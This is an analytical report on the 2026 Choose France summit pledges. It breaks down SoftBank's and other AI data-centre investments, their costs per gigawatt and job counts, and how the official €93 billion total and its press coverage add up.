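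The arrangement gives Schneider a very large customer. Blum told Agence France-Presse that the company would help design and supply all the equipment for the project. The partners signed their agreement at the Élysée on the morning of 1 June, the day of the summit. SoftBank did not disclose the terms, the cost of the factories or their opening date, and it did not say whether the €45 billion includes them.

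Son also suggested that France could become a centre for manufacturing and exporting AI robots, and Macron said he wanted to "double down" on the idea. The announced factories are less ambitious. SoftBank would contribute robotics and automation to producing enclosures and power modules, with no commitment to make robots for sale.

### 8,600 construction jobs and 900 operations jobs

SoftBank's main release promises "thousands of high-skilled jobs" without breaking the number down. The press kit does:

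| Type of job | Expected number |
|---|---:|
| Construction of the three data-centre sites | About 8,600 |
| Operations at the three sites | About 900 |
| Industrial cluster in Dunkirk | 350 |

The plan would therefore create about 1,250 permanent jobs, which Nord France Invest rounds to 1,200. SoftBank reaches "thousands" only by including temporary construction work. On these figures, the data centres alone would create one operations job for every €50 million invested.

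Business France does not specify whether the construction figure of 8,600 is the number of people who will be working at the busiest moment or the total who will have worked on the sites at some point before 2031.

Le Bosquel would have 400 of the 900 operations jobs, or 400 per gigawatt. Bouchain and Loon-Plage would share the other 500, or about 240 per gigawatt. The joint venture with Sesterce may have used a broader definition for Le Bosquel, since its 400 jobs include security and maintenance. Larger sites may also need fewer people per gigawatt, which would explain a lower ratio at Loon-Plage but not at Bouchain, the smallest of the three. These figures exclude the remaining 1.9 GW of the full plan.

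### Who pays, who rents and who buys the chips

SoftBank did not say in its two releases how it would finance the plan. On 1 June, Son said that SoftBank would not put in all of the money itself and would use project financing, as it already does in the United States.

In project financing, lenders provide money to a company set up for one project and rely mainly on that project's income for repayment. A data centre's income is usually rent under long contracts. SoftBank's own contribution could therefore be much smaller than the €45 billion planned cost of the first phase.

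Lenders will want to know who the tenants are. SoftBank's release describes the expected customers broadly, as AI companies, cloud providers, businesses, public institutions and research organisations. Son was more specific, saying the company had "hyperscalers as our customers", a term for the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He didn't name any, and it is unclear whether he meant signed customers for the French sites or SoftBank's existing customers elsewhere.

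The likely tenants also complicate the repeated claim in SoftBank's release that the project will support European technological sovereignty. A Japanese company renting French data centres to American cloud providers would increase the computing power located in Europe, but would not by itself give Europeans control over that computing power.

To build the sites, SoftBank plans to work with "SB Energy and other strategic partners". SB Energy, which SoftBank backs, is an American developer of power plants and data centres. SoftBank did not specify in its release whether SB Energy will own part of the French projects, manage their construction or supply their electricity.

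The largest omission from the €75 billion is the computer chips. Son said that the €75 billion was for the data centres and that the total would be close to $750 billion with "the chip and system". Quartz, citing CNBC, reported the same figure from the event, so it was not a transcription error. The €75 billion therefore appears to cover the buildings, power supply and cooling, while the computers inside would cost several times as much.

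Even so, $750 billion looks too high. SoftBank's 10 GW project in Ohio could cost $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 5 GW in France would cost $250 billion, a third of Son's figure. He may have been including several generations of chips, since operators replace them every few years, or he may have misspoken.

Nobody has pledged this larger sum, and it is not part of the summit's total. SoftBank has not announced a chip order for France or said whether it or its tenants would buy the chips. Its ability to finance even the buildings was already in question, because it had just scaled back a planned $10 billion loan after some lenders hesitated, according to Berthelot.

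## The other AI and data-centre pledges of 1 June 2026

Business France lists five more pledges alongside SoftBank's under the heading "AI infrastructure". They are much smaller, and the sums don't all cover the same costs, since Nebius's includes chips and SoftBank's does not.

| Investor | Site | Capacity | Sum | Standing at the summit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Brookfield | Escaudain, as well as Cambrai | 700 MW at Escaudain | €10 billion more, for a total of up to €30 billion | Partner chosen for Escaudain, studies continuing |
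| Nebius | Béthune | 240 MW | Over €8 billion | First phase due in 2026 |
| MGX and Bpifrance | Not yet chosen | Not given | About €7.5 billion | Site selection "imminent" |
| Verne and Ardian | Paris region | 500 MW | Up to €5 billion | Grid connection expected by 2030 |
| Phoenix Group | Lyon region | 18 MW | Over €100 million | Land, permits and grid connection secured |
| Phoenix Group | Elsewhere in France | About 500 MW, probably including Lyon | Up to €4 billion | Potential projects |

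### Brookfield's €10 billion and Data4's €5 billion

Brookfield expects to raise its investment in French AI infrastructure from the €20 billion of February 2025 to up to €30 billion. According to Business France, the €30 billion covers the Cambrai site, which Brookfield had already announced, and a new site at Escaudain, a former steelworks near Valenciennes. Brookfield's subsidiary Data4 will develop the Escaudain site.

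The site was new to the summit, but the project was already public. Data4 had become the local authority's exclusive partner there in late 2025, and *Data4 Chosen for €5bn Data Center Project in Northern France* (Oladimeji, 2026) put the cost at €5 billion in January. On 12 June, after the summit, Data4 (2026) confirmed that figure for four data centres with a total capacity of 700 MW.

That is only half of Brookfield's extra €10 billion. Data4 did not mention the other half in its release, and Business France did not break down the €10 billion in the press kit.

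The most likely explanation is that Brookfield's figure covers more than data centres, as its first pledge did. In February 2025, Brookfield planned to invest up to €15 billion in data centres through Data4, and another €5 billion in related infrastructure such as data transfer, chip storage and power generation (Brookfield, 2025). If the new €10 billion is split in the same proportions, about €7.5 billion is for data centres. Of that, €5 billion would go to Escaudain, leaving €2.5 billion for Cambrai or another site.

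This doesn't fit Business France's description, in which the two sites account for the full €30 billion. Subtracting Data4's €5 billion would leave €25 billion for Cambrai, where Brookfield hopes to reach 1 GW. Cambrai would then cost more than three times as much per gigawatt as Escaudain, which is hard to believe unless only the Cambrai figure includes computers.

Data4 plans to invest over €20 billion by 2030 across its six European countries, including the €5 billion for Escaudain. Brookfield's maximum for France alone is €30 billion. Unless Data4 greatly exceeds its plan, much of Brookfield's money would have to go through other companies or come after 2030.

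The €5 billion for Escaudain is the firmer part of the pledge but is still at an early stage. According to DCD's *Data4 confirms €5bn plan for 700MW AI data center in northern France* (2026), Data4 said that feasibility studies had gone well and that further studies and preliminary works would take another 12 months, but it gave no construction schedule or first-phase capacity. La Porte du Hainaut, the local authority, expected the first opening from 2030, according to its *Annonce d’un projet majeur d’implantation d’un campus de data center* (2025).

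The Cambrai project is less certain. *Canada’s Brookfield to pour €20bil into French AI infrastructure* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) called it the "crown jewel" of the original €20 billion, but sixteen months later DCD reported only that Data4 "could" develop a campus there.

Business France expects the Escaudain campus to create 2,400 "indirect" permanent jobs, meaning jobs elsewhere in the economy. La Porte du Hainaut also gives a figure of 2,400, but expects more than 2,000 employees to be on the campus every day. "Indirect" is the more believable description, because SoftBank plans only 900 operations jobs for more than four times Escaudain's capacity.

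### Nebius in a former tyre factory

Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out computing power for AI, pledged over €8 billion to turn the former Bridgestone tyre factory in Béthune into a 240 MW data centre. It had already announced the project in February, according to the Reuters report *Amsterdam-based AI firm Nebius to build 240MW data centre near Lille, France* (Sterling, 2026).

Nebius's partner, Azur Datacenter, is to pay for construction, while Nebius buys the Nvidia chips. Data Center Map's *Azur Datacenter* puts the investment in the building at €1.5 billion. It is unclear whether the €8 billion includes that sum, but either way, most of the money is for computers and the cloud service that runs on them.

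The Nebius data centre should open much sooner than the other projects. It would start at about 27 MW, grow to 120 MW during 2026, and reach its full 240 MW by 2027 or 2028, according to Nord France Invest's *Dutch company Nebius is setting up the first AI data center* (2026). Business France gives 2027 for the full capacity. By October, the plan was to open a first 60 MW in December, according to Mestayer's *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center* (2026).

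At 240 MW, Béthune is too small for RTE's fast-track connection, but reusing a factory gives the project an existing building and energy facilities. The nearby gas network may help supply the site while its electrical capacity increases, though the partners had not settled the technical details in June. Burning gas would be awkward for a project that France presents as a product of its low-carbon electricity.

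### A second Campus AI, location to be announced

MGX and Bpifrance pledged about €7.5 billion for a second site for Campus AI, their joint venture with Mistral and Nvidia, which is behind the Fouju campus. The partners had not chosen the site by the summit and did not give its capacity, but they signed in front of Macron at a ceremony that The National's *MGX chooses France, Emmanuel Macron says amid AI deal* (2026) describes as "sealing the deal".

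The joint venture now aims for up to 3 GW across France. Fouju should eventually have 1.4 GW, which leaves up to 1.6 GW for the second site and any later ones. If the second site had all of that, the €7.5 billion would come to only €4.7 billion per gigawatt, less than for any other data centre whose sum and capacity are both in the press kit. The sum is so low that it more likely covers a smaller campus or just a first stage, as the €8.5 billion for Fouju did.

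In their statement, carried in Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026), the partners describe the second site as doubling the initial investment. The comparison is loose, since doubling €8.5 billion would take another €8.5 billion.

Unlike SoftBank's plan, Campus AI has the advantage of a known customer. Mistral, a shareholder, will have access to computing capacity at the different sites, although the partners did not say how much it will rent. Part of the money may also be French, since Bpifrance is a French state bank, but the partners' statement does not give each one's share of the €7.5 billion.

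### Verne and Ardian near Paris

Verne, a data-centre company, and Ardian, the private equity firm that has backed it since 2024, plan to invest up to €5 billion in a 500 MW campus in the Paris region. Business France lists Verne as British, while Verne calls itself Nordic. Although the summit is for foreign investors, Ardian is French and would be investing in France through its own company.

Ardian and Verne jointly announced that the campus will be in "one of France's largest industrial hubs", without naming the hub. They expect the first phase to reach just over 200 MW by 2030, whereas Business France gives about 250 MW for that phase.

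About a third of the money for Ardian's data centre would be equity and the rest debt, according to the Financial Times' *French private equity group Ardian backs €5bn AI ‘gigafactory’ outside Paris*. If the project reaches the full €5 billion, that would be roughly €1.7 billion of equity and €3.3 billion of debt. The data centre would take up about 20% of the site, and research and industrial units would take up the rest. Mathias Burghardt, who runs Ardian in France, was confident of having the grid connection by 2030.

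Business France describes the Paris campus as "designed as an AI Gigafactory". This does not mean that it has won backing from the European Union's AI Gigafactories programme for very large computing centres. Ardian belongs to AION, a consortium bidding to host one of these centres in France. EDF (2026), another member, announced the bid on 20 May. The campus is to be one of the sites that support the bid, but the bid is for a separate €10 billion project. Ardian did not make its €5 billion pledge conditional on winning.

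Ardian also plans to spend up to €3 billion on 2.5 GW of renewable energy by 2030, partly to avoid a backlash over the campus's electricity use. Burghardt said this would match the data centre's consumption. That is possible if the new plants average a fifth of their maximum output, which is reasonable for a mix of wind and solar. But they won't always produce electricity when the campus needs it, so the campus will still depend on the grid on windless nights.

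### Phoenix has the smallest project and the most complete paperwork

Phoenix Group, an Abu Dhabi company that began in bitcoin mining, pledged more than €100 million for an 18 MW data centre near Lyon with the French developer DC Max. When Phoenix Group (2026) announced the project on 13 May, it had already bought the land, and the site had its permits and grid connection. Construction was to start in July, with delivery between late 2027 and early 2028. As far as their announcements show, none of the other four pledges had all three of land, permits and a grid connection by the summit.

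The "up to €4 billion" for about 500 MW in France is much less firm. It comes from DC Max's list of possible projects, which totals over 1 GW. The companies value the list at about $8 billion. Phoenix has preferential access to it, but no announced obligation to build any of the projects.

The €4 billion figure may also be a currency error. Half of $8 billion is $4 billion, or about €3.4 billion at the 1 June exchange rate in Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*. Either the French projects cost more than the average, or someone replaced the dollar sign with a euro sign without converting the amount.

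### Why a gigawatt costs €6 billion or €33 billion

The cost per gigawatt of planned capacity varies very widely between the projects. For Verne and Ardian, €5 billion for 0.5 GW works out at €10 billion per gigawatt.

| Project | Sum | Capacity | Cost per GW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix, Lyon | Over €100 million | 18 MW | €5.6 billion |
| Data4, Escaudain | €5 billion | 700 MW | €7.1 billion |
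| Phoenix, French pipeline | Up to €4 billion | About 500 MW | €8 billion |
| Verne and Ardian | Up to €5 billion | 500 MW | €10 billion |
| SoftBank, first phase | €45 billion | 3.1 GW | €14.5 billion |
| Nebius, Béthune | Over €8 billion | 240 MW | €33 billion |

Nebius's figure is about six times Phoenix's, mainly because it includes computers. Phoenix will build the data centre and lease it to customers. It told TheEnergyMag that it would not own any graphics processors at Lyon (*Phoenix Group Launches European AI Data Center Push With 18MW France Buildout*, 2026). Its pledge therefore covers the site, building, power supply and cooling, and its tenants will pay for the computers. Nebius sells computing power, so it has to buy the computers itself.

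The property consultancy CBRE estimates that construction alone costs $10 million to $14 million per megawatt, according to Sterling's article on Béthune. That is about €8.6 billion to €12 billion per gigawatt, a range that includes Verne and Ardian's figure. Data4 and Phoenix's Lyon project are below this range. A joint venture that Orange and the investor Morrison announced in July is also below it, at €3 billion for 400 MW, or €7.5 billion per gigawatt, according to Reuters' *Orange, Morrison plan French data centre venture to meet AI demand*.

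Some of the remaining difference may come from how companies measure capacity. Escaudain's 700 MW is gross power, which includes cooling and other equipment as well as computers. La Porte du Hainaut expects a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, so the campus will draw 1.2 MW for every megawatt that reaches the computers, and the computers would get about 583 MW. On that basis, Escaudain costs €8.6 billion per gigawatt, at the bottom of CBRE's range.

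SoftBank's pledge is the outlier at €14.5 billion per gigawatt, which is above CBRE's range even though Masayoshi Son said that the sum excludes chips. SoftBank has not published a breakdown, but the sum might include the factories in Dunkirk, expensive grid works or an allowance for rising prices until 2031.

The available comparisons for the full cost of a gigawatt, including chips, come from companies' own plans. Nebius is building a $10 billion site in Finland with a capacity of up to 310 MW, according to Pattanaik (2026), in *Nebius to build 310MW AI factory in Finland’s Lappeenranta*. That is about $32 billion, or €28 billion, per gigawatt. Based on figures in Fortune (2026), SoftBank's Ohio project would cost $50 billion, or about €43 billion, per gigawatt. Béthune's figure, €33 billion per gigawatt, is between the two. These figures are less reliable than an independent estimate,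 and Ohio's is very round, but they suggest that a fully equipped data centre costs around three or four times as much as an empty one.

The amount pledged is therefore a poor guide to the size of a data centre. Nebius's pledge is larger than Verne and Ardian's but would pay for less than half the capacity. At Nebius's cost per gigawatt, the pledge for the Verne and Ardian campus would be about €17 billion, and the pledge for SoftBank's first phase alone would be about €103 billion, more than the summit's headline total. At Verne and Ardian's cost per gigawatt, Nebius's pledge would be only €2.4 billion.

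### Factories for data-centre equipment

Two other pledges are for making data-centre equipment. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, and Bull, a French maker of supercomputers, plan to invest an initial sum of more than €120 million in a production line in Angers for AI motherboards (the main circuit boards of servers), according to Maddyness.

DSBJ, a Chinese manufacturer of printed circuit boards, pledged an initial €50 million to convert some of the French factories of GMD, a company it has acquired. The converted factories would gradually start producing AI equipment and modular data centres, which arrive on site in prefabricated sections.

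These sums are small by data-centre standards and together would pay for about 17 MW of Verne and Ardian's campus. But a factory needs far less electricity than a data centre, and it can keep selling to data centres in other countries if the French ones are delayed.

Foxconn's chip-assembly project with Thales and Radiall, a pledge from the 2025 summit, has moved beyond preliminary talks. The three have created a company for it, and Maddyness reported that Foxconn would break ground near Bordeaux.

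### Software companies pledge offices, staff and training

Business France lists six more companies under "AI Innovation, Research, and Training Ecosystem". Most of them sell software, and their pledges are largely for people and offices.

| Company | Sum | Period | Main uses |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Salesforce | €2 billion | Through 2030 | AI hub in Paris, workforce, training |
| HPE | €350 million | Five years | Research centre and AI laboratory in Grenoble |
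| Databricks | Over €258 million | Three years | 200 hires, training, business development |
| Workday | Over €200 million | Three years | Staff and partnerships in Paris, Lyon and Marseille |
| SAP | About €100 million | First three years | Cloud and AI services from three data-centre sites |
| Oracle | None given | 2026 | New office in Paris |

HPE and SAP come closest to building AI infrastructure. HPE, an American server manufacturer, will equip its laboratory with new servers, graphics processors and cooling systems, and recruit about 80 engineers. SAP, the German business-software company, plans to offer cloud services from three sites in the Paris region in early 2027. It also plans to seek SecNumCloud qualification, the French state's security label for cloud providers. Its €100 million pledge is part of a €300 million plan that runs to 2032. Neither company gives a capacity in megawatts,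 so their pledges can't be included in the cost comparison.

The other pledges hardly face the usual obstacles to a data centre. Databricks, for example, can hire 200 people without a 400 kV power line. Its pledge would create more jobs than the 120 or so Nebius expects at Béthune, for about a thirtieth of the money. But pledges of this kind are harder to check later. A finished data centre is easy to see, whereas a company that already has French staff would have spent some money on salaries and offices even without an announcement.

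The press kit's €2 billion for Salesforce looks like another currency error. Business France describes the pledge as raising a 2022 plan from $3.5 billion to $5.5 billion, and Maddyness reported the pledge as $2 billion. That is about €1.7 billion at the summit's exchange rate, so if the pledge was in dollars, the press kit overstates it by nearly €300 million. Databricks' €258 million, by contrast, is a correct conversion of $300 million.

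## How the €93 billion adds up

The government published the total and a paragraph on each of the 71 announcements, but the press kit gives no totals by sector. The breakdown below is this report's own calculation from those paragraphs. It comes to €92.9 billion, which rounds to the government's figure.

| Group | Pledges, in € million (a dash means no sum) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI infrastructure | SoftBank 45,000; Brookfield 10,000; Nebius 8,000; MGX and Bpifrance 7,500; Verne and Ardian 5,000; Phoenix 4,000 | €79.50 billion | 85.6% |
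| AI equipment | Foxconn and Bull 120; DSBJ 50 | €0.17 billion | 0.2% |
| AI software, research and training | Salesforce 2,000; HPE 350; Databricks 258; Workday 200; SAP 100; Oracle – | €2.91 billion | 3.1% |
| Tourism, logistics and consumer goods | VGP 1,500; InPost 500; Amazon 400; E-Sport Foundation 250; Boluda 250; DHL 160; Diageo 150; Mango 66; Newell 40; PPG 40; Ikea 35; Coleo 2; GXO – | €3.39 billion | 3.7% |
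| Energy | EDP 1,300; Enertrag 1,100; BioEsol 200; Octopus 150; Alfa Laval 50; Prysmian 28; Danfoss 10; El Sewedy – | €2.84 billion | 3.1% |
| Steel, paper and other industry | Marcegaglia 600; Smurfit Westrock 600; Ecolab 100; Linde 55; Zwilling 42; Baker Hughes – | €1.40 billion | 1.5% |
| Health | Boehringer Ingelheim 500; Sandoz 150; GSK 140; Stallergenes Greer 125; Adragos 50; Sartorius 50; PTC 45; Curium 32; B. Braun 20; Chiesi –; Luma – | €1.11 billion | 1.2% |
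| Space, defence, metals and machinery | USA Rare Earth 175; Venturi Space 150; Tekever 100; Liebherr 90; Scania 68; PLD Space 35; Andritz 25; Horiba 20; EOS 10 | €0.67 billion | 0.7% |
| Finance | Freedom Holding 500; Revolut 100; London Stock Exchange Group 12; Checkout.com – | €0.61 billion | 0.7% |
| Food and farming | Mars 100; Ferrero 60; Claas 50; Symrise 37; Vicky Foods 25; Terramar 14 | €0.29 billion | 0.3% |
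| All 71 announcements | | €92.89 billion | 100% |

Many paragraphs contain more than one figure, so the total depends on a few counting rules. When a company is adding to an older plan, the table includes only the addition. When a figure is given as "up to" or "over" an amount, the table uses that amount. Adragos, a German drug manufacturer, gave a range of €40 million to €60 million, so the table uses the midpoint, €50 million. For SAP, it includes only the amount for the first three years.

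The kit has 71 company paragraphs, but the list of companies at the front has 72 names because GSK appears twice. A separate box covers Foxconn, Thales and Radiall's chip-assembly company, which could attract more than €250 million by 2033. It is not in the table because it was announced in 2025.

On this count, AI infrastructure makes up about 86% of the total, and SoftBank alone about 48%. Including equipment, software, research and training brings the AI share to 89%. The groups follow the press kit's headings, and moving companies between them changes little. Counting Liebherr's engine plant in Colmar, which is expanding to serve data centres, and Horiba's project in Loos, which combines sensors with AI, would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the AI share.

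### Which SoftBank, Brookfield and Phoenix figures are in the total

A matching total doesn't prove that every amount is right, but it rules out some interpretations of the largest pledges. The table below shows how the total changes when one pledge is altered at a time.

| Change | Resulting total |
|---|---:|
| None | €92.9 billion |
| SoftBank at its full plan, €75 billion | €122.9 billion |
| Brookfield at its whole plan, €30 billion | €112.9 billion |
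| Phoenix at its Lyon site only, €0.1 billion | €89.0 billion |
| Amazon at its three-year plan, €15 billion | €107.5 billion |

Macron (2026), in *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son*, said SoftBank accounted for "nearly half" of the €93 billion, with €45 billion confirmed. He added that the total excluded further SoftBank investment, which could bring the company's plan to €75 billion.

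The €93 billion must include Brookfield's investment at €10 billion, the amount that Business France calls an additional investment. The total for Choose France 2025 included a separate €10 billion from Brookfield, so the two summits together have counted €20 billion of a plan worth up to €30 billion. The remaining €10 billion dates from the AI Action Summit of February 2025 and is in neither total.

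Judging only from the arithmetic, the government seems to have counted Phoenix's full €4 billion to reach €93 billion. About €3.9 billion of that is for projects that are only possible, an amount equal to more than a third of all the non-AI pledges combined.

The total also rounds to €93 billion, at €92.8 billion, if the government counted only Phoenix's Lyon site but used cumulative figures for nine other companies that were enlarging older plans or starting longer ones: Marcegaglia, InPost, Revolut, GSK, Sandoz, Venturi Space, Tekever, SAP and Vicky Foods. This seems less likely, since the government would have had to use additions for Brookfield and Salesforce but cumulative totals for the smaller companies. The published figures don't rule it out, though. It would lower the AI infrastructure share to about 81% and leave SoftBank's almost unchanged.

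The figures for Phoenix and Salesforce were probably in dollars, not euros. If both were, the corrected total would be €92.0 billion rather than the €93 billion the government announced.

The choice of figure can matter a lot even outside AI infrastructure, as Amazon's case shows. According to ActuIA, the company confirmed at Versailles a three-year, €15 billion plan it had announced in early May. The press kit mentions only four logistics sites worth over €400 million, and the €93 billion total is too small to include the rest of the plan.

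Only about a fifth of the €93 billion is counted at maximum figures, though ActuIA also describes the whole total as an aggregate of maximum scenarios. The pledges from Brookfield, Verne and Ardian, Phoenix, BioEsol and Octopus are counted at their "up to" figures and total about €19.4 billion. Roughly €11 billion more, mostly from Nebius and VGP, consists of stated minimums. A sum of maximums would count SoftBank at €75 billion.

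Seven announcements have no published amount. Oracle, Luma, El Sewedy and Checkout.com are opening offices or legal entities in Paris. Chiesi is adding production lines for respiratory medicines near Blois, with about 100 jobs. GXO, an American logistics company, expects to create more than 1,000 jobs at three warehouses. Baker Hughes has a three-year plan that includes a new assembly and testing building at Le Creusot. The government may know these amounts and have included them in the €93 billion, but if the other figures are right, rounding leaves room for only about €0.6 billion across all seven.

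### The conflicting figures in the press

Most news reports gave the correct total of €93 billion, and any errors they made were about SoftBank's share, which is €45 billion. Rose and Bridge wrote for Reuters that half of the money was for SoftBank's project, which is fine as a round figure, and GDN Online ran the same wording. Capacity's *SoftBank AI campus drives record €93bn investment haul at Choose France summit* (2026) wrongly put the share at "more than half", when it is about €1.5 billion less than half.

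*France secures $102B in foreign investment at Choose France summit* (Park, 2026) correctly gives the share as "nearly half", but its dollar total is wrong. At the exchange rate Park used for SoftBank's plan, €93 billion is about $108 billion. $102 billion is roughly €87.5 billion, so the headline may mistakenly use the converted total for the eight earlier summits.

The €75 billion caused more confusion. Brussels Signal's *France lands record €93 billion in foreign investment* called SoftBank's pledge of up to €75 billion the summit's largest single commitment and gave the €45 billion first phase in the next paragraph. A reader who stopped before that would conclude that SoftBank accounted for four-fifths of the total, leaving €18 billion for the other 70 announcements. Those announcements add up to almost €48 billion.

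Official sources did the same as journalists. Business France's summary of 5 June gave the €93 billion at the top and listed SoftBank below it at "up to €75 billion", without mentioning the €45 billion. In his remarks at the Élysée, Macron described the €93 billion as investments "in data centres and in AI, of course", which would make the AI share 100%, but a few sentences later he also listed critical minerals, steel, health, and electric trucks and tractors.

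Two newspapers reported an AI investment figure larger than the summit's €93 billion total. In *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, Chang (2026) reported for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes that companies had pledged more than €110 billion for AI and data centres at Choose France. The Israeli newspaper Maariv also put France's AI investments at "more than €110 billion" in *צרפת רוצה להפוך למעצמת AI* ("France wants to become an AI power").

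This fits a count that includes SoftBank's full plan. With SoftBank at €75 billion, the six AI infrastructure pledges total €109.5 billion, and all the AI pledges together total €112.6 billion. Chang does put SoftBank at €75 billion, but attributes the whole sum to the three northern sites, which account for only €45 billion. The figure is also very close to the €109 billion that Macron announced at the AI Action Summit in February 2025, but that was a different set of pledges.

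Chang's article also gives a combined capacity of about 10 GW. SoftBank's full 5 GW, Campus AI's 3 GW, Escaudain's 0.7 GW, 0.5 GW each for Verne and Phoenix, and 0.24 GW for Nebius add up to 9.9 GW. But the 3 GW for Campus AI includes the Fouju campus, whose investment was already counted in the 2025 total. The €93 billion excludes Fouju and covers only SoftBank's first phase, so the corresponding capacity is about 5 GW plus whatever MGX and its partners build at their second site, or at most 6.6 GW.

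### The other €10.3 billion

On 2 June the economy minister, Roland Lescure, told the National Assembly that the summit's investments were in "all kinds of sectors", in reply to a question from the deputy Lebec (Lebec, 2026, *Sommet Choose France*). He was right by number of announcements, since 57 of the 71 have little or nothing to do with AI, but those 57 make up only 11% of the total value.

Lescure then gave three examples: a Vorwerk factory that makes kitchen robots, a €500 million investment by Thésée Datacenter, and the Orano and XTC battery project in Dunkirk. None is among the 71 announcements, so they are not a sample of the €93 billion. He may have meant them to answer the part of Marie Lebec's question about how earlier pledges had turned out, since Vorwerk, Orano and XTC appear on the map of previous editions.

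Most of the non-AI pledges are modest. The median among the 51 with a stated amount is €68 million, the amount the Swedish truck manufacturer Scania plans to spend at Angers so it can assemble diesel and electric trucks on one line. The smallest is €2.1 million from Coleo, a Spanish textile recycler, for a plant in Lavelanet that will sort used clothes and employ 60 people.

Five companies account for half of the money:

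| Company | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|---|
| VGP (Belgium) | Over €1.5 billion | Deliveries in 2027 and 2031 | Business parks and warehouses |
| EDP (Portugal) | €1.3 billion | By 2030 | Wind, solar, batteries and grid equipment |
| Enertrag (Germany) | €1.1 billion | By 2030 | Renewable power and batteries |
| Marcegaglia (Italy) | €600 million more | Not given | Steelworks at Fos-sur-Mer |
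| Smurfit Westrock (Ireland) | Nearly €600 million | Three to five years | Modernising and decarbonising its paper-packaging sites |

The property developer VGP plans to spend €1 billion by 2029 on a million square metres of buildings for other companies to occupy, on 250 hectares of brownfield land. It expects 5,000 direct jobs over six years, but those jobs depend on finding tenants, much as SoftBank's data centres do. The kit also gives a final figure of 1.5 million square metres, to be delivered in two phases, but not how the remaining €500 million or so is divided between them.

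EDP and Enertrag are both continuing existing work in France. EDP has invested more than €2.7 billion there and installed 1.4 GW. Enertrag wants to reach 1 GW by 2030 and promises at least 100 MW of new renewable and battery capacity each year. Its projects include a 120 MW hub in Hauts-de-France, where two wind farms and a battery will share a single grid connection. The two companies' combined €2.4 billion is small compared with the data-centre pledges. Enertrag's hub is in the same region as SoftBank's first phase but has less than 4% of that phase's capacity, and wind farms run at full output only part of the time.

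Marcegaglia first pledged €600 million for a steelworks at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, in 2024, and has now doubled that amount. Business France describes the plant as the first new steelworks in France for more than 50 years. It will make steel with electricity, so it needs the same low-carbon power that attracts data centres. The announcement contains no opening date.

The next three pledges are worth €500 million each. Boehringer Ingelheim will expand production of animal medicines and vaccines at sites around Lyon and in Toulouse. InPost, the Polish owner of the parcel company Mondial Relay, plans to automate its distribution centres. Freedom Holding, a financial group from Kazakhstan, wants to build a business in banking, payments and brokerage, with more than 200 jobs. The paragraph on its pledge contains no date and no description of what the €500 million will buy.

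Pledges also vary in how much building they will fund. Mango's €66 million is for 45 new shops. Diageo's €150 million will go into "people and brands", so some of it is probably for marketing. The E-Sport Foundation pledged €250 million for a single summer event, more than any of the summit's pledges for space, defence, metals or machinery.

Larger investments do not always bring more jobs. Amazon expects to create more than 3,000 permanent jobs with its €400 million, while SoftBank expects about 1,250 from €45 billion, including jobs at the Dunkirk factories.

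### More than the eight earlier summits together

Macron said that the 2026 edition alone had raised more than all the previous ones combined, and most newspapers repeated this. The official figures support this claim. The yearly totals from 2018 to 2025 add up to €87.7 billion, for 231 announcements. The English press kit rounds this to €88 billion, while the French version, *9e édition du Sommet* (2026), gives €87 billion, the figure Macron used.

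The 2026 total exceeds that of the first eight summits combined by only about €5 billion. If SoftBank's first phase had been 12% smaller, 2026 would not have exceeded the earlier total. The margin also depends on using the official figures for the early summits. The figures reported at the time for 2018, 2020 and 2022 (€3.5 billion, more than €8 billion and €6.7 billion) raise the earlier total to at least €91.2 billion and reduce the margin to less than €2 billion. But €20.8 billion of the 2025 total confirmed pledges already made at the AI Action Summit. Without those, the first eight summits total €66.9 billion, well below the 2026 figure.

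The Connexion's *Foreign investors pledge more than €90 billion in France* (2026) instead compares the summit with single years, putting its total at more than double that of 2025 and more than six times that of 2024. These ratios are also correct, but they depend heavily on SoftBank, without which the 2026 total would be €47.9 billion. That would still be a record for a single summit, 17% above 2025, but a little over half the combined total of the previous eight.

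Taking out the data centres changes the picture much more.

| Summit | Headline total | Data centres | Everything else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | €15 billion | €7 billion, including other AI | €8 billion |
| 2025 | €40.8 billion | About €26 billion | About €15 billion |
| 2026 | €92.9 billion | €79.5 billion | €13.4 billion |

The 2025 row counts most of the pledge from the warehouse company Prologis as data-centre investment, which is an assumption. If it is correct, data-centre pledges grew by about €53 billion between 2025 and 2026, slightly more than the headline total did, and all other pledges fell by roughly 8%.

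The only available figure for 2024 combines data centres with other AI investment, so the fair comparison is between the amounts not listed under AI. These rose by almost 30%, from €8 billion in 2024 to €10.3 billion in 2026. A few large pledges could account for the increase, since those from EDP and Enertrag together exceed it.

Outside AI, the ninth summit was bigger than the seventh and probably smaller than the eighth. The 57 non-AI announcements were worth about as much as the official €10.8 billion total for 2022, and would have made a respectable but not historic summit on their own.

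The €93 billion excludes the projects counted at the second Choose France – Édition France, the domestic version of the summit, which the government held in Paris on 23 November 2026. The government counted 273 projects worth €42.5 billion there, up from 151 projects worth €30.4 billion at the first, according to the IT news site Le Monde Informatique. Only 81 of the 273 projects were new, and these were worth €14.9 billion. The largest data-centre investment among the 273 was the Orange and Morrison joint venture. Adding the two totals would also mix new pledges with a domestic list that is about two-thirds older projects by value.

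## What the pledges were said to be worth

Within days of the summit, critics were questioning what France would gain from the €93 billion in pledges. franceinfo's *Cela ne fait pas une dynamique industrielle* (2026), published on 4 June, reviewed the projects announced since 2018 and advised caution about their effect on the economy, particularly on jobs.

### Twenty finished projects out of 36

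The clearest official count of finished projects dates from June 2021, when the government published a tally for the first three summits in its press kit for the fourth.

| Status in June 2021 | Projects | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finished | 20 | €2.3 billion |
| Under way | 14 | €4.2 billion |
| Dropped | 1 | €9 million |
| Total given | 36 | €6.5 billion |

The rows add up to 35, so one project is missing. Between 17 months and three and a half years after the announcements, companies had finished more than half of the projects and abandoned almost none. By value, though, they had finished only 35%, because the larger projects were taking longer.

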